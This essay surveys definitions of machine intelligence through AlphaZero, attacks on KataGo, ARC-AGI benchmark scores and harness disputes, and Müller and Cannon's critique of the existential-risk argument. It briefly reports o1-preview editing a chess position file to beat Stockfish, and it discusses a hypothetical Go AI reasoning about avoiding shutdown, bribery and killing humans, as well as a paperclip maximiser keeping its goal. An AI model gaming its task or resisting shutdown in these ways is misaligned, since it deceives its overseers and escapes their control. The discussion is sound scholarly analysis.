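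Chollet's formula, taken literally, leads to a similar conclusion. It compares a learner with the shortest program that solves the task, however long that program takes to run. For Go, the shortest program is probably one that tries every legal continuation to the end of the game and picks a winning move. It would take longer than the age of the universe to choose a move, but it consists of little more than the rules and a few lines of code. AlphaZero starts with the rules and a search procedure, which is nearly the whole solution. Its P is therefore close to 1 and its generalisation difficulty is close to 0. The 21 million games add almost nothing to E, because hardly anything is left to learn.

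AlphaZero therefore scores close to zero, as Chollet would expect, but not for the reason he gives. He objects to using unlimited data to gain skill, while AlphaZero's score under the formula is low because it has the rules. To match his argument, the formula would have to be limited to programs fast enough to finish a game. He allows for additions of this kind, but his main formula doesn't include them.

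The same defense doesn't apply to MuZero or OpenAI Five, because neither starts with a model of how its game works. They have to learn this by playing, which is experience in the ordinary sense.

### How the definitions rate them

| Definition | Deep Blue | AlphaZero after training on Go | AlphaZero's learning procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill | Superhuman at chess | Superhuman at Go | None until it has trained |
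| Universal intelligence (Legg and Hutter) | Very low | Very low | Probably higher, but slow learning costs it reward |
| Conversion ratio (Chollet) | Close to zero | Doesn't apply to a finished product | Low |
| Instrumental intelligence (Müller and Cannon) | Very high within chess | Superintelligent within Go | Depends on what it has learned |

Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below an agent that most programmers could write in an afternoon. This agent keeps a table of the rewards that have followed each action after each observation, chooses the action with the best record 90% of the time, and otherwise acts at random. It would be hopeless at chess, but it picks up simple patterns in many environments where Deep Blue can do nothing. Legg and Hutter also observe that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still play formidably, while Deep Blue would be useless until people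 had reworked it.

AlphaZero does better on this test if it is allowed to train again. In 2020, Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at DeepMind worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik on nine variants of chess, including one without castling and one in which players can capture their own pieces. They gave AlphaZero the new rules, and it learned each variant from scratch without anyone having to write a new formula for judging positions. But Kasparov could play a new variant at once, using most of what he already knew.

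Chollet distinguishes a learner from the trained product, and AlphaZero's training procedure is more general than any network it produces. Silver and colleagues used nearly identical settings for chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with a form of general learning, limited to three games, and notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well.

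AlphaZero's method is also more general than it seemed in 2019, when Chollet wrote that he knew of no use for AlphaGo or AlphaZero outside board games. DeepMind has since adapted it to find faster ways to multiply matrices, with AlphaTensor in 2022, and to prove theorems, with AlphaProof in 2024. In both cases, researchers still had to do much of the adapting themselves, first turning the problem into something like a game, with legal moves and a way to tell when it was won.

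Müller and Cannon call AlphaGo and AlphaZero superintelligent because each finds excellent ways of reaching a given goal in a formally described environment. The word is misleading, because neither program comes close to meeting Bostrom's definition of superintelligence. AlphaGo shows only that instrumental intelligence can be superhuman in one domain and absent elsewhere. Someone who defines intelligence as skill would say much the same.

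### Whether dense sampling explains the skill

Chollet suspects that such game programs are conceptually close to his lookup table, and that they win because they have been trained on situations similar to each one they encounter.

AlphaZero can't play Go simply by looking up stored positions. There are about 2 × 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and its network trained on about 2.9 billion, fewer than one in 10¹⁶⁰ of them. Most legal positions would never arise in a sensible game, but after the opening, nearly every position in a real game is new. Looking up the nearest stored position would not help much either, because two Go positions can differ by a single stone and have opposite winners.

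If AlphaZero relies on similarity, it must have learned which similarities matter, whereas Chollet's table has a fixed rule for judging them. He could reply with the weaker but more plausible claim that the learned rule itself comes from dense sampling and works only for the kinds of position that self-play produces.

Much of the skill also comes from calculation during the game. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, DeepMind's 2017 paper on AlphaZero's immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, gives ratings for the program with and without search. The network alone scored 3,055, not far below the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion. With search, it scored 5,185. On this scale, a lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. The network alone could therefore already judge unfamiliar positions well, and search made the program much stronger by calculating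 the consequences of moves from the current position.

In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues, including Kramnik, published *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*. They took ideas that human players use, such as material advantage and king safety, and trained simple statistical models to predict them from AlphaZero's internal activity. Many of the predictions were accurate, although nobody had taught AlphaZero these ideas. It learned the rough value of the pieces early in training and subtler ideas, such as king safety, later.

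Information can be present in a network without affecting its moves, so this doesn't prove that AlphaZero uses the ideas. Two other studies come closer. Lisa Schut and colleagues extracted patterns of play from AlphaZero that seemed to be missing from human games, and used them to make puzzles for four top grandmasters. All four got better at solving such puzzles after studying AlphaZero's answers, so at least some of what it had learned was useful to people too. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied Leela Chess Zero, an open program modelled on AlphaZero. In positions with one clearly best line of play, they could read the move two turns later from the network with 92% accuracy. When they tampered with this information, the network chose its current move less well.

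A table of stored positions would not need to represent a future move. These findings are good evidence that the networks generalise within their games by something better than crude matching. They also count against comparing the networks to Block's machine, which only searches a list. But they do not show how far the generalisation extends.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo, an open Go program that learned by AlphaZero's method, is far stronger than any person. In 2022, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program to beat it, and described the result in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*. Their attacker learned much as AlphaZero did, but it played against a frozen copy of KataGo instead of itself. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

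The first version won mainly on a technicality, by getting KataGo to end the game too early under the scoring rules. A later version won by capturing stones. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling every empty point next to it. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then slowly surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo seems not to respond to the danger until it is too late to save the ring, and it then loses the game. This attacker won more than 97% of its games, even when KataGo searched deeply enough to be superhuman. The attacker is otherwise a poor player, and amateurs beat it easily.

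People can use the trick too. The *Financial Times* reported in 2023 that Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, won 14 of 15 games against a program based on KataGo without a computer's help.

The contest was arguably unfair, because the attacker could play millions of games against an opponent that never changed, and a human champion might also lose under those conditions. This would be a good excuse if only a computer could exploit the weakness, but it is less convincing because Pelrine, a human, could exploit it too. His opponents at a Go club would presumably see what he was doing after losing one or two games this way, while KataGo would lose again.

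But the frozen KataGo is a trained product, so it had no chance to adapt. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues, including Pelrine, tested what happens when the learner gets that chance, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* They tried three defences, and trained a new attacker against each:

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developers add positions from the ring attack to its training | 91% |
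| Attacker and defender train against each other in repeated rounds | 81% |
| A different type of network replaces the original | 78% |

Some of the defences worked against known attacks, but none worked against the new attackers, most of which used another form of the ring attack. KataGo apparently learned to recognise the particular rings it had trained on, but not what they had in common.

Chollet's weaker claim would predict this. Self-play rarely produces such rings, because two strong players have no reason to build them, so the program gets little practice with them and misjudges them. KataGo generalises well to new positions of the usual kind, but badly to an unusual kind that an amateur can understand. On Chollet's scale, that is still local generalisation, although in Go it covers an enormous number of positions.

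### The AI effect

Some people see judgements like these as part of a pattern of bad faith, known as the AI effect. The AI historian Pamela McCorduck complained that whenever a computer learned to do something, such as play good checkers, critics would say, "that's not thinking". Chollet also cites Reed's observation that we would consider a person who beat the world chess champion very bright, but a machine that does so stops seeming intelligent once we know how it works.

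In 1973, the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell listed what people need to play chess, including planning, evaluating, redefining the situation and several kinds of learning. Many researchers assumed that a machine would need these abilities too. When Deep Blue won, Chollet writes, they found that they had learned how to build a chess program but little about human thought. A machine can play chess with shortcuts instead of the general abilities people rely on.

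Chollet therefore thinks the AI effect rests on confusing a process with what it produces. In his view, the intelligence behind Deep Blue belonged to its engineers, and skill at a single task can never demonstrate intelligence unless that task is to acquire skills across a broad range of other tasks. The critics' mistake was accepting chess as a test of intelligence in the first place, not rejecting it after Deep Blue won.

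This explanation works well for Deep Blue. It works less well for AlphaZero, whose engineers could not play Go at its level and could not have written down its judgements, so something other than the engineers discovered them. Chollet can credit the learning system with that discovery and dispute only how efficiently it learned, but he would then be conceding more than someone who says "that's not thinking".

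Explaining a machine's success by saying that the task allowed shortcuts could also excuse too much. If critics say this in hindsight about every task that machines master, no success could ever count as evidence that a machine is intelligent. Legg and Hutter expect our concept of intelligence to keep changing as technology advances, and note that memory and arithmetic once seemed to be hallmarks of intelligence. Some of this change is ordinary learning, since nobody knew in 1973 how far search could go in chess. Critics could avoid explaining away every success by saying beforehand what would change their minds. Legg and Hutter's remark about new rules for chess provides a fair test of this kind, and AlphaZero's learning algorithm passes part of it.

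### Why the skill stays on the board

Müller and Cannon ask why nobody is afraid of AlphaZero if it is superintelligent in the instrumental sense, and how a program that knows only an 8 × 8 board could consider anything outside it. A person playing chess with a child may let the child win, or stop because something more important has come up. The imagined AlphaGo that considers bribing its opponent would need the same ability to look beyond the game.

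Some of AlphaZero's limitations are mundane. It takes in only a description of the board. In Go, its output is one of 362 options, a stone on one of the 361 points or a pass, so it could not offer a bribe even if it had worked out that a bribe would help. Its training rewards it for the result of the game under the rules, and when it plans ahead, it considers only further positions. More practice would improve its moves but would not give it any new kinds of action.

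It also depends on failures being quick and harmless. AlphaZero could lose millions of games because each one took less than a minute of a single chip's time. MuZero learned without being given the rules, and EfficientZero learned with far less practice, but both still had a game they could restart and a score that measured their performance. Learning to run a company or break into a network by trial and error would be slower and more expensive, and some failures would be irreversible. Learning efficiency does matter for such tasks, because a system that needs fewer attempts can learn in more settings.

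But a faster learner with AlphaZero's inputs and outputs still couldn't affect anything beyond the board, though a much worse chess player with different inputs and outputs might. In 2025, Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI behaviour, asked language models to win against Stockfish and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. OpenAI's o1-preview had no chance of winning by playing chess. In some games, it edited the file that recorded the position to give itself a winning advantage, and Stockfish resigned.

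## Whether skill and learning efficiency come apart in current AI systems

Language models are a harder case than game-playing systems because one model has many skills that nobody built in one by one. For several years they looked like clear examples of skill without learning efficiency. They passed professional exams after training on more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, but they failed small puzzles that most people solve in under a minute. In 2026 the best models began to solve those puzzles. Whether they now learn efficiently depends on what the puzzles measure and how one counts the training text.

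### The ARC puzzles

Chollet published the puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, together with his definition in 2019. Each puzzle consists of pairs of coloured grids, at most 30 cells by 30. In one puzzle, the first grid of each pair contains green lines, and the second is identical except that every area enclosed by green is yellow. The test-taker studies usually about three pairs, then gets a new first grid and must produce the second with every cell correct.

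Solving the puzzles requires only what psychologists call core knowledge, which people have at birth or acquire very early. It includes the ideas that objects persist, that shapes can be symmetrical or enclosed, and that some things pursue goals. *ARC-AGI Series*, a guide by ARC Prize, the foundation that now runs the tests, explains that questions in English would favour whoever had learned English.

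The puzzles are a practical substitute for Chollet's conversion ratio, which nobody can calculate. They hold priors and experience roughly constant. All test-takers should start with similar relevant knowledge, they see the same few examples, and each puzzle has its own rule. Differences in scores should then reflect how well test-takers turn a little information into a skill.

ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the format of the earlier puzzles but combines several rules in one puzzle or uses symbols whose meaning the test-taker has to work out. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), people spend about 300 seconds on one of these puzzles, compared with 30 on an earlier one.

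ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games that have no instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes until the player acts. The player has to discover what the keys do and what counts as winning. Each game has several levels, and the later ones combine ideas from the earlier ones.

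The designers tried to make every game new. They checked whether a single program could solve two games and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. If so, the games were probably too similar. This test is a practical version of Chollet's relative complexity. ARC Prize published 25 of the games and kept 110 private, 55 for testing companies' models and 55 for a competition.

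### How ARC-AGI-3 counts experience

The first two tests fix the amount of experience and measure skill. ARC-AGI-3 also measures the experience, by counting the player's actions. The score for a completed level is

(human actions / AI actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the human figure is 10 actions and an AI takes 20, it scores 25%. If it takes 100, it would score 1%, though in practice ARC Prize stops a model after five times the human number. The report's text caps a level's score at 115%, but its equation caps the ratio of human to AI actions before squaring it, which would allow 132%. Later levels count for more, with weights rising from 1 to 5 in a five-level game. An AI that matches the human figure on the first three levels, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth would score (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%. The score for a game can't exceed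 the weighted share of levels completed, so using fewer actions than the human figure on early levels can't make up for failing the last one.

To set the human baseline, ARC Prize had ten members of the public try each game and kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, while others gave up. The baseline for each level is the median performance among people who completed it, so it leaves out those who got stuck. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

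Actions are only an approximate measure of experience in Chollet's sense, since one key press may reveal an important rule and another may reveal nothing. The scoring rule also doesn't count thinking. A model can use a huge amount of computing power to simulate what might happen, but its score depends only on the moves it makes.

### The scores

Early progress on ARC-AGI-1 was slow. The winning entry in a 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answer immediately did poorly, and according to the technical report, this was still true in March 2026. The large gains came from systems that adapt during the test, either by adjusting their network on a puzzle's examples or by reasoning at length before answering. An early version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 reached 87.5% in December 2024.

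ARC-AGI-2 brought scores back down. The released version of o3 scored 3.0% in May 2025. By December, ARC Prize listed Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 a puzzle. The best competition entry, which had to run on limited hardware, scored 24% for $0.20 a puzzle. GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, reached 92.5% in July 2026. In testing, people had solved every puzzle in the set, although the average tester solved only about 60% when ARC Prize launched the benchmark.

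The scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose even faster:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score on private games |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Standard harness | 62.7% |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra, Provider Adapter harness | 99.9% |

ARC Prize published the figure for Opus 5 in *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and those for Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The March and September results are not perfectly comparable. When ARC Prize announced Claude Opus 4.8's score of 1.5%, it said it had reworded its prompt to invite models to carry notes forward, and that it would not retest six earlier models because doing so would cost about $40,000. But the new wording is unlikely to account for much of the rise from 0.5% to 62.7%.

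Astra's runs on the set of 55 games cost $26,098 with the Standard harness (about $475 per game) and $18,817 with the Provider Adapter (about $342 per game). ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It also estimated that a brain would use less than a tenth of a cent of electricity per game. People are still far more efficient when measured by money or energy, neither of which Chollet included in his main formula.

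### The harness dispute

A harness is the software that passes a game to a model, returns the model's moves to the game and manages what the model can remember. The official harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every action, though the model could still see its past moves and some brief notes. When this record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest parts.

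OpenAI thought that much of its model's apparent stupidity came from this. It reran the public games with two settings that it uses in its own products, one that preserves the model's reasoning between actions and one that summarises old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again at every turn.

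According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that its standard set-up leaves out every company's special settings so that comparisons between models are fair. It had good reasons to distrust harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some while looking at only three games. With one of these harnesses, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of one public game, up from zero without it. On another game, it scored zero with or without the harness. Much of the skill on the first game seems to have come from the people who designed the harness.

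ARC Prize now publishes both kinds of result. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter uses memory features built by the model's developer. Astra's score depends heavily on which harness is used. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that with reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter, 34 points more than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many reports did, including its own, because the two models used different harnesses.

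Some critics treat the adapter score as inflated. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that researchers objected to software that rival developers cannot use. This objection matters for ranking companies' models, but much less for judging whether Astra learns efficiently. Preserving and summarising one's thoughts helps in any long task and gives no hints about these games. Human testers kept their memories between moves, so testing with the adapter is closer to the conditions they played under. The 62.7% score is a fair measure of a narrower ability, how well the model does when it must write down everything it will need to remember.

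### Efficient learning or bought skill

With the adapter and at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had predicted before the launch that even an AI that could finish the games would need far more exploration than people do. In OpenAI's announcement of Astra, ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, calls the model a step change "in how efficiently it learns".

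The replays give some idea of how Astra does it, and they show it doing more than looking up stored answers. It keeps notes in its own shorthand, recording the positions of objects, the rules it has inferred and the sequence of moves it plans. In a game with moving guards, using a different harness that let it run code, it wrote one program to find routes through the maze, another to predict the patrols and a third to compare its predictions with what happened.

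The other reading is that practice bought the score. The technical report, whose development team includes Chollet, explains how this could happen with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 even though the test puzzles are private:

1. A model invents new puzzles in the same style.
2. It tries to solve them, and a program checks the answers.
3. The developers train the model on the reasoning that led to correct answers.
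4. They repeat this until there are millions of solved puzzles, so that most private ones resemble something in the collection.

The report argues that something like this did happen, intentionally or not. Its evidence comes from Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. The model received the puzzles as grids of numbers, and ARC Prize's prompt didn't include the test's name or the colour each number stands for. Yet in its reasoning the model called 3 green and 6 magenta, which matches the standard ARC colour scheme. This is good evidence that Gemini had trained on ARC material, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from that training, since knowing the colours doesn't reveal the rule of a new puzzle.

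The same could have happened with ARC-AGI-3. When Opus 5's score jumped to 30%, The Decoder noted that Anthropic had not explained the gain and that targeted data and reinforcement learning were plausible causes. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model through rewards, as was done with AlphaZero, is well suited to small games with a clear way to win. ARC Prize's account of Astra's result gives the number of actions in the test but not how many similar games the model had played in training.

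Engineering can raise scores. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (Banwait, preprint, November 2026) describes an entry for the competition track, which runs without internet access on a single graphics chip. An early version with a borrowed harness scored at most 0.27 out of 100 on the hidden games. The final version scored 16.53, compared with 1.21 for the winner of the competition's first stage. Much of the new work was code that turns each grid into a list of objects and works out which are enclosed, symmetrical or within reach, so in Chollet's terms the programmer had supplied some of the core knowledge.

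Banwait concludes that models fail these games because they can't see them properly, not because they plan badly. In his main test, Gemini 3.1 Pro used more than 200 actions without finishing a level when it received the grid as numbers. It finished in 12 actions with an annotated picture, and in six when it could also write code. But he ran each version only once. ARC Prize had concluded from Opus 4.6's success with a harness that the format was not what held models back. If Banwait is right, low scores in early 2026 may have been weaker evidence about learning than ARC Prize thought.

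Crude memorising can't explain Astra's result, because the private games are harder than the public ones, differ from them by design, and passed a check for novelty. If Astra got its ability from practice, that practice carried over to 55 games it had apparently never seen. KataGo's practice did not carry over as well to a new kind of ring. But the games share a format, a small set of controls and a design style. Someone who has played a thousand puzzle games also learns the next one quickly, and on Chollet's account much of that speed comes from a prior. A harder test would vary the kind of task as well as the rules, and include a record of what the model had practised.

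### What ARC Prize now claims

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. In April 2026, its *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* introduced data on 458 human testers and stated, "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." Five months later a model, Astra, had beaten the human baseline, but ARC Prize still declined to call it AGI. It described Astra as meaningful progress towards generalisation, but said that the benchmark's games are bounded, with fixed rules and goals, unlike the real world. It is now looking for ways to test open-ended innovation.

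ARC Prize had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so this only resembles the AI effect. The technical report describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, which is bound to change. Measuring that gap is a sensible way to choose research problems, but no single ARC test can settle whether a machine is intelligent, because each new version consists of tasks that current machines do badly.

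The report's more substantial claim is that reasoning models work only where they have enough knowledge of a subject and a reliable way to check answers. It says human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of the subject in this way. A 1982 experiment by Richard Griggs and James Cox gives reason to doubt this. They gave students a rule and asked which cards they would turn over to see whether it had been broken. Almost nobody chose correctly when the rule concerned letters and numbers, but about three-quarters did when a rule with the same logic concerned the legal drinking age. People too reason better about things they know, so they may differ from the models only in degree.

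### Whether pretraining is a prior or experience

ARC Prize counts what happens after the test begins. But a language model has already learned, in pretraining, to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text. In Chollet's formula, anything useful from pretraining counts as a prior if learning the task starts when the test does, because it is then part of the starting state. Pretraining counts as experience if learning starts earlier, with an untrained network of random numbers.

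Those who favour the first option often compare pretraining with evolution. A baby's brain results from hundreds of millions of years of selection, and nobody adds those years to the time it takes a child to learn a game. Chollet's definition of a prior partly supports them, because it measures what the starting state contains, not how much evolution or training produced it. P is the same whether a network was trained on one trillion words or a hundred trillion, if it ends up with the same useful information.

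The comparison is weaker for content. Everything evolution passes on must fit in the genome, which has about three billion letters and would take up less than a gigabyte. The weights of Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model take up about 800 gigabytes. These are only upper limits, since most of either is irrelevant to any one task, but the model has room for far more specific knowledge. Chess problems and video games also played no part in human evolution, while the text on the internet includes many game guides, logic puzzles and discussions of ARC itself.

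If pretraining counts as experience, Llama 3.1 has had far more of it than a child. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on about as much language as a child encounters, estimate that children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on more than 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which comes to about 11 trillion words, over 100,000 times as many.

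Children also learn from sources other than words. LeCun estimated in 2024 that a four-year-old has taken in about 50 times as much data through the eyes as the largest language models get from text. But Chollet counts only information that is relevant and new, and much of what a child sees is neither. Children born blind also learn to speak well, so sight can't account for much of the gap in language. The 11 trillion words of pretraining support many skills, including translation, programming and law. A fair comparison for any one skill would count only the share of those words that helps with it, and nobody knows how large that share is.

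The three ways of counting can rank the same person and model differently. Suppose both learn a new game, and the model needs half as much experience in it as the person, roughly Astra's advantage in actions. The other figures are invented. The example uses P (priors), E (experience) and GD (generalisation difficulty) from Chollet's formula, with value and skill set to 1.

| What counts | Person: GD / (P + E) | Model: GD / (P + E) | Ahead |
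|---|---|---|---|
| Only experience in the game, with priors assumed equal | 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.83 | 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.2) = 1.25 | Model |
| Pretraining as a prior | 0.5 / (0.2 + 0.4) = 0.83 | at most 0.4 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.5 | Person |
| Childhood and pretraining as experience | 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.5 | 0.5 / (0 + 20) = 0.025 | Person |

In the second row, the model already has 60% of the solution, so at most 40% can be new to it. In the third row, its E is so high because each repetition of a lesson adds to E again.

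ARC-AGI-3 works as in the first row, which gives the right ranking only if people and models start with similar relevant knowledge. With equal GD, the model in this example stays ahead as long as its priors exceed the person's by less than 0.2, the amount of experience it saved. So the dispute over Astra depends largely on how much it knew about games of this kind beforehand. The first row is still the most useful for predicting how fast a model will pick up a new task next week, because the pretraining has already happened. The third is more useful for judging whether the training method is good.

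### Learning with less data

The gap might close if models need so much text only because developers have never had to make do with less. BabyLM provides some evidence for this. In its first year, 2023, the best models trained on no more than 100 million words beat some models trained on trillions, mainly on tests of grammar. But many entries trained on the same text many times, and the limit of ten passes that the organisers set in 2025 still allows a billion words of training. The tests also cover much less than a 13-year-old can do.

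In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), Konwoo Kim and colleagues at Stanford examined how far extra computing power can replace training text. They could match an ordinary method with about a fifth of the data by making networks larger, combining the predictions of several, and discouraging them from memorising. That saving is useful but small compared with a 100,000-fold gap.

CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and a colleague, uses no pretraining. It starts a small network from random weights for each ARC puzzle and trains it on that puzzle alone. Training searches for the most compact description of the examples, and that description also fills in the missing grid. ARC Prize reports that CompressARC solves between 20% and 34% of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, depending on the set, and about 4% of ARC-AGI-2. Liao built some priors into the network by designing it to treat all colours alike and all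 directions alike, but its only training data is a handful of grids. It may therefore be more intelligent by Chollet's measure than models that score three times as high.

### What models learn from a prompt

A language model can also learn without any change to its network. In 2020, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI showed in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that GPT-3 could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt, the text a user gives it. For example, given the definition of a made-up word, it could use the word in a sentence. They described pretraining as a slow outer loop of learning and learning from the prompt as a fast inner loop. They said they couldn't tell whether the model was learning new tasks or recognising tasks from its training.

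A language that hardly appears on the internet provides a better test. Kalamang, spoken in western New Guinea, has fewer than 200 speakers. In 2024, Google gave its model Gemini 1.5 a Kalamang grammar book, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model then translated between English and Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material, which looks like efficient learning from very little experience. But in a paper published in 2025, Seth Aycock and colleagues repeated the exercise with several models and found that they had learned mainly from examples, as they do in pretraining. Nearly all the benefit came from the translated sentences, and hardly any came from the grammar explanations that a linguist would study first.

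Learning from a prompt complicates Chollet's distinction between a learner and its trained product. Astra's weights did not change while it played ARC-AGI-3, so it counts as a product. But it still worked out the rules of each game, so it is also a learner. However, it kept what it learned in its notes, and without them it would have to work out the rules again.

Models and people may still differ most in retaining what they learn. In 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Developers have since built systems that keep and revise their notes. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that reviews its memory whenever it loses a game or reaches a new level, and rates each entry on a scale from an untested guess to a repeatedly confirmed rule. One model can also use another's notes. Bedi's *100% on the ARC-AGI-3 public set* (2026)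 reports that Gemini 3.7 Flash, a smaller model, scored 96.42 using manuals written by GPT-5.6. But those manuals covered the same public games, so the smaller model had something like a walkthrough, which Chollet would count as a prior.

Changing the network itself is harder. In 2025, Adam Zweiger and colleagues at MIT built a system called SEAL that writes its own training material from a new text and then trains on it. Afterwards, it correctly answered 47% of questions about the text without seeing the text again, up from about 33%. But as it trained on more texts, it got worse at answering questions about the earlier ones.

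ARC-AGI-3 does not test for this kind of forgetting, because a model starts every game with the same network and no notes from the last one. The human testers played about nine games in a session and could use what they had learned in earlier games.

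## Whether the argument for existential risk uses two meanings of intelligence

Müller and Cannon think the standard argument for existential risk uses the word "intelligence" in two senses. An argument's conclusion follows only if its words keep the same meaning throughout. If a bank is a safe place to keep money, and the Thames has two banks, it doesn't follow that the Thames has two safe places to keep money. A difference in meaning matters less when people describe a system like Astra, because they can disagree about whether it is intelligent and still agree about everything it does.

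Müller and Cannon accept both premises of the argument for existential risk, but each in a different sense of "intelligence". The first premise, which they call the singularity claim, is that superintelligent AI is realistic and would escape our control. It concerns general intelligence, the kind people have, at a much higher level. The second, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal. It concerns instrumental intelligence, which is roughly what Bostrom and Russell mean by the word. An agent with general intelligence can ask whether its goals are worth pursuing, while one with only instrumental intelligence takes them as given.

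One could reply that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a superintelligence would have both. Müller and Cannon answer that the orthogonality thesis would then hold only for the instrumental part of its mind, and that the rest might still lead it to better goals.

### Giving the word one meaning

Müller and Cannon try to repair the argument by using the same meaning in both premises. If both are about general intelligence, the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful. A person brought up to care only about counting grains of sand could think about this goal and give it up, so a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same. To deny this, they say, someone would have to claim that intelligent agents couldn't reflect on their goals, wouldn't reflect on them, would never revise them, or wouldn't act on the revision. They reject all four because people sometimes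 reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

The orthogonality thesis is only that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could have bad goals. Some people revise their goals, but that doesn't show that every intelligent agent must. Müller and Cannon read the thesis as the stronger claim that intelligence has nothing to do with the ability to reflect on goals, and much of their case depends on this reading.

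If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the difficulty is instead with the singularity claim. Müller and Cannon grant that an AI could be superhuman in this sense, but such an AI works within a frame, the range of things it treats as relevant to its problem. A chess program's frame is the board, and they ask how the program could ever look beyond it.

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro has described a chess computer whose goal is to play as well as possible. It eventually realises that more computing power, a secure electricity supply and its own survival would all help. Müller and Cannon reply that this computer's intelligence is no longer merely instrumental. They compare a foot soldier, who works out how to carry out an order, with a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They argue that an AI that can redefine its problem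 as the general does has general intelligence, so it should also be able to reconsider its goals.

They illustrate this with a much improved AlphaGo, which they call AlphaGo+++. People who warn about AI risk suppose that it could have thoughts such as these:

- It can't win if someone turns it off.
- It could rob a bank and bribe its opponent to lose.
- Killing all humans would improve its chances of winning.

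But the AI supposedly could not think that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that stabbing people hurts them and is best avoided, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. "The line seems to be arbitrary," Müller and Cannon write. They suspect that intelligence lies on a continuum from strictly instrumental intelligence to unlimited reflection on goals, and that no point on it is both general enough to threaten humanity and too limited for ethics.

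They also consider two extra assumptions that might save the argument. One is relativism, the view that no goal is better than any other. If relativism were true, an AI would have nothing to discover by reflecting on its goals. They object that people who warn of existential risk neither state nor defend this assumption, and that it would reduce those people's warning to the claim that extinction is bad according to their own ethics.

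The other assumption is that an AI might see what is right without being motivated to do it. David Hume thought that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act, while Immanuel Kant thought that greater rationality brings better moral insight and more motivation to follow it. Müller and Cannon call this assumption possible but ask, among other things, whether an AI without motivation would be dangerous at all. This question seems misplaced, because an AI with no moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to win at Go.

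They accept that very capable instrumental AI could still cause significant damage if people design or use it badly, and that this might be a catastrophic risk. They say only that the danger would not come from superintelligence escaping our control. They also admit that they may have made a mistake or overlooked a sound argument.

### Judging a new goal by the old one

In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), the mathematician Olle Häggström replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can't think of any aspect of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal, so he sees no need for a second kind.

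He agrees that a superintelligent AI would be able to reflect on its goals, since by definition it could do nearly everything people can do, only better. How often it would reflect on them is an open question and may depend on its design. But he thinks it would rarely change its final goal as a result.

His example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Suppose it considers whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal. Its only standard for comparing the two is how many paperclips would result. Keeping its present goal will usually result in more, so it doesn't switch.

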